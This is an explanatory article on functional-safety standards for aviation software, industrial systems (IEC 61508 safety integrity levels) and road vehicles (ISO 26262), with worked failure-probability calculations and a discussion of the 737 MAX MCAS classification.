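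The FAA also distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended. An error, such as a mistake in a requirement, may cause a failure but does not count as one. An analyst therefore has no rate to enter in the fault tree for a programming mistake, so the tree's result holds only if the software has no dangerous errors.

This condition can matter more than everything in the fault tree. Suppose the hardware failures behind a catastrophic failure condition add up to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is half the limit. If the software also contains a flaw that would cause the same catastrophe once in ten million hours, the calculated rate stays the same, but the true rate is about 10⁻⁷, two hundred times the calculated one.

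DO-178C states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate for it, and that safety analysts cannot use the levels as they use hardware failure rates. People in the industry nevertheless often make the mistake of describing level A software as proven to fail less than once in a billion hours. The table from Rapita Systems, for instance, has a column headed "failure rate" with 10⁻⁹ in the row for level A. Pai explains that the level and the failure rate are connected only through severity. A catastrophic failure condition leads both to a target of 10⁻⁹ for the condition and to level A for the software.

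### Whether more checking means fewer failures

The grading system still depends on some link between rigour and failure rate. Regulators allow hazardous failure conditions to occur a hundred times as often as catastrophic ones, and they require the software involved to meet two fewer objectives. Rushby calls this a conundrum because the additional objectives provide more evidence that the software is correct, but it's unclear why that should make failures rarer by any particular amount.

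His answer builds on earlier work by other researchers and uses the idea of "possible perfection". Perfect software would never cause a safety failure, however long it ran. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but one can attach a probability to it, and more checking should raise that probability. Since perfect software doesn't fail, in a simplified form

P(software fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails, if imperfect).

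Nuclear regulators assume that the software in a protection system is imperfect, so they set the probability of imperfection to 1 and use statistical testing to show that the probability of failure, if the software is imperfect, is below about 10⁻³. If they accepted that careful development makes the first probability less than 10⁻¹, testing would only have to show 10⁻² for the second. Aviation regulators disregard the chance that imperfect software might run without failing, which amounts to setting the second probability to 1 and relying entirely on the first.

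Taken literally, a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ would then require a probability of imperfection of about the same size, and Rushby does not believe that development assurance achieves this. From the incidents on record, he estimates that recent aircraft software may fail at an overall rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. He adds that manufacturers test complete systems so heavily that software with flaws remaining after the tests might fail with a probability below 10⁻³. Level A would then only need to reduce the probability of imperfection to about 10⁻⁴.

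These are rough guesses, and even the last one may be too optimistic. If one program in ten thousand were flawed, the handful of flawed programs that incidents have already revealed would imply tens of thousands of certified programs, unless the flawed ones were developed at lower levels. The formula explains how evidence of correctness could reduce failures, but it doesn't give the probabilities.

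The main evidence that the system works is its service record. When Rushby wrote, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, although there had been one accident with serious injuries and several incidents. Software had also made flying safer. Systems that warn pilots of approaching terrain had largely eliminated a kind of accident that used to cause half of all aviation deaths.

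But the industry's good record doesn't show how much the DO-178 documents contributed to it, because other plausible causes were present while the industry used them. Rushby lists several: investigators examine every accident and incident, new airliners closely resemble old ones, and a few companies with long experience write most of the software. Aircraft makers also supervised their suppliers closely, though he saw this weakening as companies outsourced more work.

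According to Rushby, essentially all failures of flight software came from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. This is good evidence that the industry reliably turns requirements into code, whichever practices are responsible. It is also evidence that engineers are less reliable at translating the airplane's needs into software requirements.

### The argument that DO-178C leaves unstated

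To find the reasoning behind DO-178C's objectives, Holloway and Graydon rewrote the standard as an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports intermediate conclusions and these support a final one. For level D, the final conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. This depends on the high-level requirements properly refining the system's requirements, and on the finished program satisfying the high-level requirements. Planning, version control and quality assurance give reason to trust the evidence.

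All of this is evidence that the software correctly implements its requirements. It supports a conclusion about safety only if the system's requirements already include everything that safety demands. DO-178C leaves that to a separate safety process, which also chooses the software's level. If that process supplies bad requirements, the software will probably implement them correctly.

Holloway and Graydon also looked for reasons why each set of objectives should be sufficient for its level, and for most of them they found none stated. Members of the committee that wrote DO-178C had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on why, and they agreed even less on why an objective belonged at one level and not another. The objectives may still be good, since people can learn from experience that a check is useful before they can explain why. But without the reasons,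 it is hard to judge a new kind of software for which some objectives don't make sense.

### The 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight-control software that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. The airplane has two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights, that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

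The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. Boeing based this classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the movement of the tail surface, counter it with the ordinary controls and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure. It checked this in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but did not simulate the false sensor reading. In the accidents, that reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

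A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, rather than the assumed four, and had considered the result catastrophic. Indonesian investigators of the first crash concluded that the assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Those assumptions had also made it seem acceptable to rely on a single sensor.

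The classification determined which tests the design had to pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor gives a false high reading once in a million flight hours. For a major failure condition, the limit is 10⁻⁵ per hour and a single failure may cause it, so the design passes at a tenth of the limit. For a catastrophic condition, the same sensor would exceed the limit a thousandfold, and the separate rule against single failures would prohibit the design at any failure rate. A fault tree does not account for the chance that someone has chosen the wrong severity class, so it could calculate the sensor's contribution correctly and the analyst would still compare the result with the wrong limit.

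The checks on the code could not reveal the problem either. The software was required to push the nose down when the angle was high, and it did. Tests written from the requirements would pass, and level A coverage would only have confirmed more thoroughly that the code matched them. In Rushby's terms the software was correct but not perfect, because perfection depends on what the requirements should have been. The two crashes count as software failures if the software is judged by perfection, but not if it is judged by correctness.

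Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, a manufacturer may still count the pilots' response when it classifies a failure condition. It should also consider what happens if the pilots respond late or not at all, and should not use their response as a substitute for appropriate system design. Boeing likewise fixed MCAS by changing its requirements. In the version the FAA approved in November 2020, the software compares the two sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never so far that the pilots cannot pull it back up.

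## IEC 61508: four safety integrity levels for industrial systems

In aviation, hardware has to meet a numerical target, and software has to be developed to a specified level of rigour. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety electronics, puts both on one scale of four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1 for the least demanding safety functions to SIL 4 for the most. Each level has a range of permitted failure probabilities, limits on the hardware design, and a list of methods for developing the equipment, and a company that claims a level for a safety function has to meet all three requirements.

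The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. According to Lundteigen, programmable controllers had reached industry in the 1980s, when plants still used electromechanical relays for their safety logic, and many engineers doubted that the controllers were suitable for that role. The engineers understood how a relay circuit behaved, whereas a software fault could stay hidden for a long time until particular operating conditions triggered it. But the controllers could report their own faults and handle much larger plants. The standard set out the conditions under which industry could use them for safety.

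### From a hazard to a level

A safety function makes a hazardous event rarer. To find out how good the function has to be, an analyst divides the frequency of the event without the function by the frequency that the company or regulator will tolerate. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in an unprotected tank would exceed its design limit once every five years, and the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years. The required risk reduction is

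(1/5) ÷ (1/10,000) = 2,000.

The function may therefore fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which is a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 5 × 10⁻⁴. This falls in the range for SIL 3.

The designer can also divide the risk reduction between mechanical and electronic equipment. If a mechanical relief valve fails on no more than one demand in 20, the electronic function needs a PFD of only 10⁻², because 1/20 × 10⁻² = 5 × 10⁻⁴. A PFD of 10⁻² lies on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen advises choosing the stricter level. The relief valve gets no SIL because it contains no electronics. The multiplication is valid only if the valve and the electronics fail independently.

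In real plants, the same accident can usually have several causes. Many companies then use layer of protection analysis, in which a team of specialists fills in a table. The team multiplies each cause's frequency by the failure probability of every layer that could stop it, then adds up the results. In Lundteigen's example, the existing layers limit tank explosions to one in 833 years, while the target is one in 10,000 years. The team adds a function that empties the tank into the flare system. With a PFD of 0.05, this function reduces the frequency to one in about 16,700 years, so SIL 1 is enough for it. The team may also count the plant's ordinary control system as a layer, but may assume that it reduces the accident frequency by a factor of ten at most.

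The answer depends on the tolerable frequency, which the standard does not specify. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), a draft of the next edition, leaves both the level of each function and the method for choosing it to the user. The offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, once in 10,000 years, and commonly sets a limit ten times lower for each event that could cause it. British practice adds a duty to keep reducing a tolerable risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Lundteigen points out that any such threshold implies accepting some deaths, however rare.

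### The permitted ranges

IEC 61508 has two tables of target ranges, one for functions that have to act less than once a year on average and one for all others. Each range includes its lower limit but not its upper limit.

| Level | PFD, for less than one demand a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for more frequent demands or continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
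| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns describe about the same accident frequency when there is one demand a year. A function with a PFD of 10⁻⁴ then allows one accident in 10,000 years. A failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour amounts to 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per year (8,760 hours), or one in about 11,400 years.

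The PFD is a poor guide when demands are more frequent. If a machine guard has to act every hour, a demand will usually follow a hidden failure long before the next yearly test, so the test does little to prevent an accident. The accident frequency is then close to the guard's failure rate, and the hourly column applies.

The lowest targets that the standard allows for a single safety system are the lower ends of the SIL 4 ranges, 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour. The hourly limit equals aviation's figure for a catastrophic failure condition, although it applies to a safety function. In its 2025 draft, the IEC explains that the limits reflect what relatively complex systems can achieve at present, and it accepts that simpler ones might do better. If a designer needs less than 10⁻⁵ per demand, they have to add another layer of protection or change the plant. Some industries do not use SIL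 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate such a function. Railways use it for many signalling functions because they have few other systems that could share the risk reduction.

### One shutdown valve, then two

Suppose that a valve has to shut off a gas pipe when the pressure climbs too high. It develops hidden dangerous failures at a rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and technicians test it once a year, so the interval τ is 8,760 hours. Its average PFD is

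λτ/2 = (2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760) ÷ 2 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻³.

The valve's figure is in the SIL 2 range, but the range applies to the whole function, which also includes a pressure sensor and a controller. The valve alone uses 88% of the permitted 10⁻², which leaves 1.2 × 10⁻³ for the sensor and controller combined.

The designer now adds an identical valve in the same pipe, so that either one can stop the gas. If the two fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t after a test is about (λt)², and the average over the year is

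(λτ)²/3 ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.

Squaring the average PFD of one valve would give 0.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is too low because the probability of having failed peaks at the same time for both valves, just before the test.

Some failures will affect both valves, for instance because dirt in the gas jams them both. With a common-cause share (β) of 10%, the calculation has two parts:

- Independent failures: (0.9 × λτ)²/3 ≈ 0.8 × 10⁻⁴
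- Shared failures: 0.1 × λτ/2 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻⁴

The total is 9.6 × 10⁻⁴, just under the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻³. Shared failures account for more than nine-tenths of it. Adding the second valve makes failure about nine times less likely, but it would be about 86 times less likely if the two valves failed independently. If valves of two different designs brought β down to 5%, the total would fall to 5.3 × 10⁻⁴.

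The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop presentation from a cross-industry group, contains a very similar pair. Each valve and its solenoid together have a hidden-failure rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The calculation uses the same β and yearly test but also includes repair time. The result is 1.05 × 10⁻³, just inside SIL 2. The 5% higher failure rate and a few days of repair time are enough to move the valves down a level.

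All of these figures assume that the yearly test reveals every hidden failure. The association checked this assumption by comparing a typical test procedure with the recorded failures of shutdown valves in OREDA, an industry database. Technicians who close the valve, time it and inspect it will find most faults, but 15% of the recorded failures were internal leaks, which need a separate leak test. Without that test, the leaks stay hidden until someone overhauls or replaces the valve. With an overhaul every ten years, the PFD of the association's pair rises from 1.05 × 10⁻³ to 2.71 × 10⁻³.

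Under the same assumptions, the single valve in the first calculation no longer reaches SIL 2:

0.85 × (8.8 × 10⁻³) + 0.15 × (2 × 10⁻⁶ × 87,600)/2 ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻².

The failures that the test misses are less than a fifth as common as those it finds, but they contribute more to this total because they last ten times as long.

### Limits on the hardware design

Besides a PFD in the right range, a SIL claim also has to satisfy IEC 61508's architectural constraints, which require a minimum of redundancy for each part of the function. The standard measures this redundancy by hardware fault tolerance, the number of dangerous faults that the sensors, the controller or the valves can have and still do their job. A single valve has a fault tolerance of 0. A pair in which either valve is enough has a fault tolerance of 1, as does a group of three sensors that needs two working.

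How much redundancy a level requires depends on the safe failure fraction (SFF), the share of a device's failures that are either safe or detected in time:

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) ÷ (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU).

Here λ_S is the rate of safe failures, such as a valve that closes when nobody needs it to. The rate λ_DD covers dangerous failures that the device's own diagnostics detect, and λ_DU covers dangerous failures that stay hidden. The standard also separates simple devices, whose ways of failing are well known, from complex ones. Most valves and switches are simple in this sense, while controllers and sensors with built-in processors are usually complex. This table gives the highest level that each arrangement can claim:

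| Safe failure fraction | Simple device, fault tolerance 0 / 1 / 2 | Complex device, fault tolerance 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 | Not allowed / SIL 1 / 2 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 |
| Above 99% | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 |

The valves in the association's example have an SFF of about 67%, if all their safe failures count. Because they are simple devices, two of them could qualify for SIL 3 based on SFF, but their PFD of 1.05 × 10⁻³ limits them to SIL 2. For sensors, SFF is often the stricter limit. Lundteigen describes a complex pressure transmitter with an SFF of 85%. A single transmitter qualifies only for SIL 1, however low its calculated PFD, so a SIL 2 function needs two.

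She compares these constraints to "brake pads" that limit trust in the calculation. A manufacturer that assumes an optimistic failure rate will calculate a low PFD and might conclude that one device is enough, but the constraints may still require a second.

But the SFF is an odd measure of safety, because it rises when a device produces more false alarms. A simple valve with hidden dangerous failures and safe failures each occurring at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour has an SFF of 50% and, used alone, can qualify for SIL 1. If its safe failures become twice as frequent, the SFF rises to 67% and the valve can qualify for SIL 2, though it is just as likely as before to stay open in an emergency.

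The standard offers another route that does not use the SFF. Under it, a SIL 3 function needs a fault tolerance of 1 and a SIL 4 function a fault tolerance of 2, while a SIL 2 function with rare demands needs no redundancy. This route requires failure rates from field experience with similar devices in similar conditions, and the analyst has to allow for their uncertainty, for example by using a value that the true rate is 90% likely to be below. The standard does not specify how much experience is enough. Lundteigen cites the certification company exida, which suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. A thousand devices would need 3.4 years to accumulate that, and a hardware or software upgrade could invalidate the data.

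### Systematic capability

The third condition, systematic capability, concerns design flaws. It is a rating from SC 1 to SC 4 of how confident engineers can be, based on how a component was developed, that such flaws will not cause a safety function of the corresponding level to fail. A SIL 3 function normally needs components rated at least SC 3.

Developers earn this grade by following prescribed methods. The standard lists techniques in tables and, for each level, marks each one as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or having no recommendation for or against it. Developers who omit a highly recommended technique must explain why. Strongly typed programming languages, which let the compiler catch many mistakes, are highly recommended at all four levels, while automatic checks for error-prone code are highly recommended only at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Project management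 is mandatory at every level, but its required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 to high at SIL 4.

Suppliers turn these tables into rules for their customers. The safety manual for a controller from ABB, the engineering company, allows programmers to use a flow-chart language for functions up to SIL 2 but not for SIL 3. They may write SIL 3 functions in a text-based language, but without loops. Independent companies such as exida and the German TÜV organisations certify the products and the procedures used to develop them.

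Field experience can also count as evidence that a component has few design faults. Borres (2026), in *Using Safety Application Notes to Aid Safety Designs*, lists how much the 2010 edition requires. The most demanding grade requires ten million operating hours over at least two years, and the least demanding requires ten thousand hours over at least one. Both also require at least ten devices in different applications. Ten thousand hours, little more than one device running continuously for a year, may be enough to expose a gross design mistake, but it provides almost no evidence about a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

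The standard prescribes methods because nobody has a reliable way to calculate how often a design flaw will cause a failure. The IEC's 2025 draft states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified and that its requirements draw on experience and judgement. The same sentence still allows a company that has met every requirement to treat the numerical target as achieved. DO-178C explicitly rejects that inference for aviation software.

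The difference matters when software is the weakest part. If the developers of a SIL 3 function follow every prescribed method but overlook a flaw that makes the function fail on one demand in 200, its actual PFD is in the SIL 2 range, yet the company can still claim SIL 3.

### Weak data, false precision and a double meaning

The calculated PFD can be no more accurate than the failure rates used to calculate it. Lundteigen acknowledges that the data, the models and the assumptions about tests are uncertain. Besides the architectural constraints, the standard's main safeguard is that it requires plant owners to record failures during operation, classify them and recalculate the PFD at regular intervals. If the result no longer meets the target, they can test more often or replace the equipment.

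This is a good safeguard against gross errors, but a single plant gathers data slowly. Fifty valves with a hidden-failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour would produce about four failures in five years, or about nine if the rate were twice as high. Six failures would not show which rate was right. The method works better when operators pool records from many plants, provided that the valves and conditions are similar.

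Calculations also look more precise than they are. For one complete safety function, the 61508 Association obtains a PFD of 1.40 × 10⁻³ with perfect tests and 3.39 × 10⁻³ with realistic ones. Both results fall within SIL 2, and the usual defence of such calculations is that each level spans a factor of ten. Near a boundary, however, a small difference can change the level. The two pairs of valves, at 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.05 × 10⁻³, are practically equally reliable, yet one qualifies for SIL 3 and the other for SIL 2. The target may be just as rough. If the pressure in the tank exceeds the limit twice as often as the team assumed, there will be twice as many accidents, even if the PFD is exactly right.

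The most far-reaching objection is that "SIL 3" can mean either that a calculation of hardware failures gave a result below 10⁻³ or that developers used the methods prescribed for the third level. Lundteigen answers that engineers need both the PFD and the level. A programmer can't use a PFD to choose a language or tests, and it leaves out some kinds of failure, but everyone involved can see from the level how much effort the function deserves.

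That is a good reason to have a graded list of methods, but it doesn't show that each grade makes software failures ten times rarer. Rushby's conundrum about aviation software is that more checking has no known effect on the failure rate. The problem is harder to avoid here because IEC 61508 lets companies count the failure-rate target as met. It is safer to treat a SIL on a certificate as two claims. One is about the hardware, and engineers can check it against failure records, however slowly. The other is that competent people followed a demanding process to develop the software.

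### Process plants, railways and machinery

Manufacturers use IEC 61508 directly when they develop and certify products. Other companies mostly use a version for their own industry. In the process industry this is IEC 61511, which plant owners and engineering firms use to assemble safety systems from devices that already have a certificate or a documented record of use. IEC 61511 has simpler redundancy rules than IEC 61508. It also requires an independent assessment before start-up and again at intervals during operation, for example every five years.

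Some companies do not calculate the level of common functions. The Norwegian oil and gas industry has a guideline with standard levels, and in an example from Lundteigen, the designers of a gas detection function take SIL 2 directly from it. This saves work and avoids arguments over uncertain frequencies, but the level reflects a typical installation and may not suit an unusual one.

European railways have separate standards for the overall process, the hardware and the software. Signalling often works continuously, so the hourly targets apply to it, as they do to many machines.

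Machine builders can choose between ISO 13849 and IEC 62061. IEC 62061 is closer to IEC 61508, but ISO 13849 was already in wide use when IEC 62061 appeared. ISO 13849 grades functions by performance levels from a to e instead of SILs. The consolidated edition of IEC 62061 from March 2026 refers to the "maximum SIL" of a subsystem (IEC, 2026), which reflects that a sensor or controller can only limit the level of a function.

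### The third edition

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The IEC circulated a draft of the third edition in February 2025, and the final vote closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The new edition keeps the four levels. According to IEC (2026), the general requirements now distinguish more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability a component has achieved. This partly answers the objection that the label has two meanings. The new edition also has more detailed requirements on people's competence and on how independent the assessors must be. New hardware requirements cover common-cause failures and diagnostic functions. The software part now covers regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work, and has new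 rules for development tools.

The 2025 draft of the new edition also addresses artificial intelligence, which Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting in safety functions. One of her reasons is that training data replace an explicit specification, so there is nothing precise to check the result against. The draft adopts a classification from a joint ISO/IEC report. The standard applies unchanged to class I software, which developers can assess with existing methods, and applies to class II only with additional requirements from a separate ISO/IEC document. For class III, where no known set of methods is sufficient, the draft offers no route to a SIL for the software, although the hardware running it can still have one.

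## ISO 26262: automotive levels and their hardware targets

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to the electronics in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011 and added trucks, buses and motorcycles in the second edition in 2018. The standard grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). A hazard gets the label QM, for quality management, if the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough to address it.

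The official guidelines to the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), explain why car makers did not simply use IEC 61508. IEC 61508 assumes a plant with hazards and safety functions that reduce them, often in a separate protection system. In a car, safety depends on the control systems themselves, such as braking and steering. IEC 61508 also assumes that a company builds a system, installs it and then validates it on site. A car maker has to finish validation before mass production starts.

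### From a hazard to a level

Analysts start with a vehicle malfunction, such as braking the driver did not ask for, and consider it in different driving situations. They rate each combination for severity (how badly it could hurt people), exposure (how often the vehicle is in that situation) and controllability (how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm). The classes below follow the 2011 edition's definitions, as given in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017).

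| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can usually avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

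The standard has a lookup table for all 36 combinations, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM.

The analysts assume that the electronics have failed and ask what would follow, so none of the ratings includes the chance of that failure. The resulting level determines how rare the failure has to be.

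Suppose that a fault makes a car brake with full force on a busy motorway. A following car could hit it at high speed and kill someone, so the severity is S3. Many people use motorways on most of their drives, which makes the exposure E4. The driver cannot release the brakes, and many of those behind will not stop in time, so the controllability is C3. The sum is 10, and the analysts assign ASIL D to the safety goal "prevent unintended full braking". Changing one rating at a time lowers the level:

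| Malfunction | Ratings | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking on a busy motorway | S3, E4, C3 | 10 | D |
| Weaker braking that 90% of drivers can handle | S3, E4, C2 | 9 | C |
| Braking so weak that 99% can handle it | S3, E4, C1 | 8 | B |
| Full braking, but only in a situation that arises a few times a year | S3, E2, C3 | 8 | B |
| Full braking, but only at speeds that cause light injuries | S1, E4, C3 | 8 | B |

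Designers can lower the level by limiting how hard the electronics can brake without the driver, which makes the worst malfunction easier to control. Parts of one function can also have different levels. In a dissertation on electromechanical brakes, which use electric motors instead of hydraulic pressure, Schrade finds that the system must guarantee gentle braking at ASIL D, while hard braking generally gets a lower level. This is presumably because drivers brake gently on every trip and hard only occasionally.

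A safety goal takes the highest level that any situation produces. Analysts could artificially lower that level by dividing the situations too finely. Motorway driving is E4, but "motorway driving at night in heavy rain" might be E2, and a long enough list of such cases would turn one ASIL D hazard into many ASIL B hazards. The standard prohibits this, though analysts have to judge when a division is too fine.

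### How far analysts agree

Khastgir and colleagues tested whether experienced people assign the same level. They gathered twelve practitioners from North America and Europe, including eight functional safety specialists who had taken part in committee discussions on ISO 26262. Three groups of four rated a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. The groups had 25 minutes to consider two events, the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist and the pod braking without cause. The researchers then reshuffled the groups and repeated the exercise.

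| Round | Levels for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | Levels for unintended braking |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| Second, with new groups | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |

Before the third round, the researchers handed out rules for rating severity and controllability from quantities such as speed and distance. The three groups again chose three different levels for each event. In the fourth round, the groups agreed on ASIL A for unintended braking but still disagreed about the collision. The researchers had written no rule for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but the exposure ratings for the collision varied more than those for severity or controllability.

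Groups in a real project would probably agree more often, because they would know more about the vehicle and have more than 25 minutes. The study was also small, and controllability is hard to rate when there is no driver. But the participants were specialists, and in the second round they disagreed by three levels about a single event. At QM the pod's electronics would have no hardware target, while at ASIL C the limit would be 10⁻⁷ per hour. An error of that size matters far more than a factor of two in a part's failure rate. Khastgir and colleagues add that higher levels make development more expensive, so the industry has a constant incentive to choose lower ones.

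### The three hardware metrics

The standard uses three metrics to judge whether random hardware failures are rare enough. Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU*, a technical note from a maker of automotive chips, lists the target values in the 2018 edition:

| Level | Probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour | At least 90% | At least 60% |
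| C | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour | At least 97% | At least 80% |
| D | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour | At least 99% | At least 90% |

ASIL A has no hardware targets. According to *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, which describes the 2011 edition, the PMHF target is only recommended at ASIL B but is required at ASIL C and D.

The article's power-steering example illustrates all three metrics. The chip that drives the steering motor fails at 28 FIT, and too much current from it could turn the wheels without a command from the driver. To prevent this, software compares the measured current with the commanded current and opens a relay if the difference is implausible. The article uses the standard's estimate that such a check catches 90% of the chip's failures, which is 25.2 FIT and leaves 2.8 FIT undetected.

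Suppose the sensors, relay and other parts that perform the check have a total failure rate of 72 FIT and are the only other relevant parts. None of their failures turns the wheels, but each disables the check. A test at every start detects all but 6 FIT of these failures, and those 6 FIT remain latent. The total failure rate is 28 + 72 = 100 FIT.

The **single-point fault metric** is the share of the total failure rate that cannot violate the safety goal without a second fault:

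1 − (2.8 ÷ 100) = 97.2%.

The 2.8 FIT in this formula is the rate of what the standard calls residual faults, the failures that an existing check misses. If a part has no check, its dangerous failures are single-point faults and count the same way.

The **latent-fault metric** leaves out the failures already counted against the first metric and gives the share of the rest that does not stay hidden:

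1 − (6 ÷ (100 − 2.8)) = 93.8%.

The **PMHF** is the probability that random hardware failures violate the safety goal at some point in the vehicle's life, divided by the hours of operation in that life. Over 9,500 hours, the missed failures contribute 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ × 9,500 = 2.66 × 10⁻⁵. The other way to violate the goal is for the check to fail unnoticed and for the chip to fail afterwards. Its probability is about

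½ × (6 × 10⁻⁹ × 9,500) × (25.2 × 10⁻⁹ × 9,500) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁹,

which is negligible. The PMHF is therefore 2.66 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 9,500 = 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

This circuit meets the ASIL D targets for the PMHF and latent faults but only the ASIL C target for single-point faults. To reach the ASIL D target of 99%, the check could miss at most 1 FIT, so it would have to catch at least 96.4% of the chip's failures. The single-point fault metric thus has a similar purpose to the architectural constraints in IEC 61508, which is to stop designers from compensating for a weak check by assuming very reliable parts. Like the safe failure fraction, it also improves if harmless failures become more common.

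The latent-fault metric reveals a problem that barely affects the PMHF. If nobody ever tested the check, all 72 FIT behind it would be latent. The latent-fault metric would fall from 93.8% to 26%, but the PMHF would rise by only about 0.3%, because the chip and the check would still rarely both fail in one car.

Kleyner and Knoell (2018), in *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)*, point out that the second edition promotes an average probability per hour over the operating life, which reliability engineers had not commonly used. For a single part with a constant failure rate, the average and the rate are practically the same. For backups they can differ. Suppose that two untested channels each fail at 10⁻⁶ per hour and that either one is enough. Over 9,500 hours, the average is

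(10⁻⁶ × 9,500)² ÷ 9,500 = 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour,

just inside the ASIL D target. By the end of that time, however, the first channel has had 9,500 hours in which to fail unnoticed, and the rate at which cars lose both is 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. An older car can therefore exceed the limit even though the design meets it on average.

Infineon notes that the standard lets manufacturers evaluate each possible cause of a violation separately instead of calculating a PMHF.

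### Where the target values come from

According to the standard's table captions, which Infineon reproduces, the values are a "possible source" for a target. For the PMHF, the hardware part of ISO 26262 also lets manufacturers derive a target from field data on similar, well-trusted designs, or use the PMHF calculated for such a design. For example, if a company's previous steering controller has a good record and a calculated PMHF of 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, the company can use that figure as the target for its new controller.

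The standard also states that the targets have no absolute significance and are useful for comparing a new design with existing ones. Comparison is a sensible use of uncertain data because some errors affect both designs equally. If a reliability handbook overstates every failure rate by a factor of three, the calculated PMHFs of the old and new controllers will both be about three times too high, and the comparison will still be fair. The comparison is less reliable if the new controller uses a different technology, because the handbook may be wrong about the two by different factors.

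Aviation derived its 10⁻⁹ target from an accident rate and a rough count of failure conditions, but none of the options in ISO 26262 starts from a tolerable number of road deaths. Whether 10⁻⁸ per hour is low enough therefore depends on whether earlier cars were safe enough, and on how much of their safety came from the hardware.

### Software has methods, not a rate

The PMHF covers only random hardware failures, so developing software to ASIL D does not establish that it fails less than once in 10⁸ hours.

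ISO says it uses the name ASIL rather than SIL mainly because IEC 61508 states its levels in probabilistic terms. An ASIL is mostly a set of requirements for preventing systematic failures, plus some numerical targets for hardware.

For software, those requirements are tables of methods. Khastgir and colleagues reproduce one on testing software units, the smallest pieces of a program. The standard highly recommends tests based on the software's requirements at every level. It recommends fault injection, in which testers introduce errors to see how the software reacts, at levels A to C and highly recommends it at D. If developers generate code from a model, then at C and D the standard highly recommends running the same tests on both and comparing the results. Developers may replace a listed method if they can explain why another achieves the same goal. ISO has published a separate specification,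 ISO/PAS 8800, for software that learns from data.

### Splitting a level between two channels

Developing a whole system to ASIL D is expensive, so the standard lets designers divide a requirement between redundant parts and develop each to a lower level. It calls this ASIL decomposition. The permitted divisions of ASIL D are:

- B(D) and B(D)
- C(D) and A(D)
- D(D) and QM(D)

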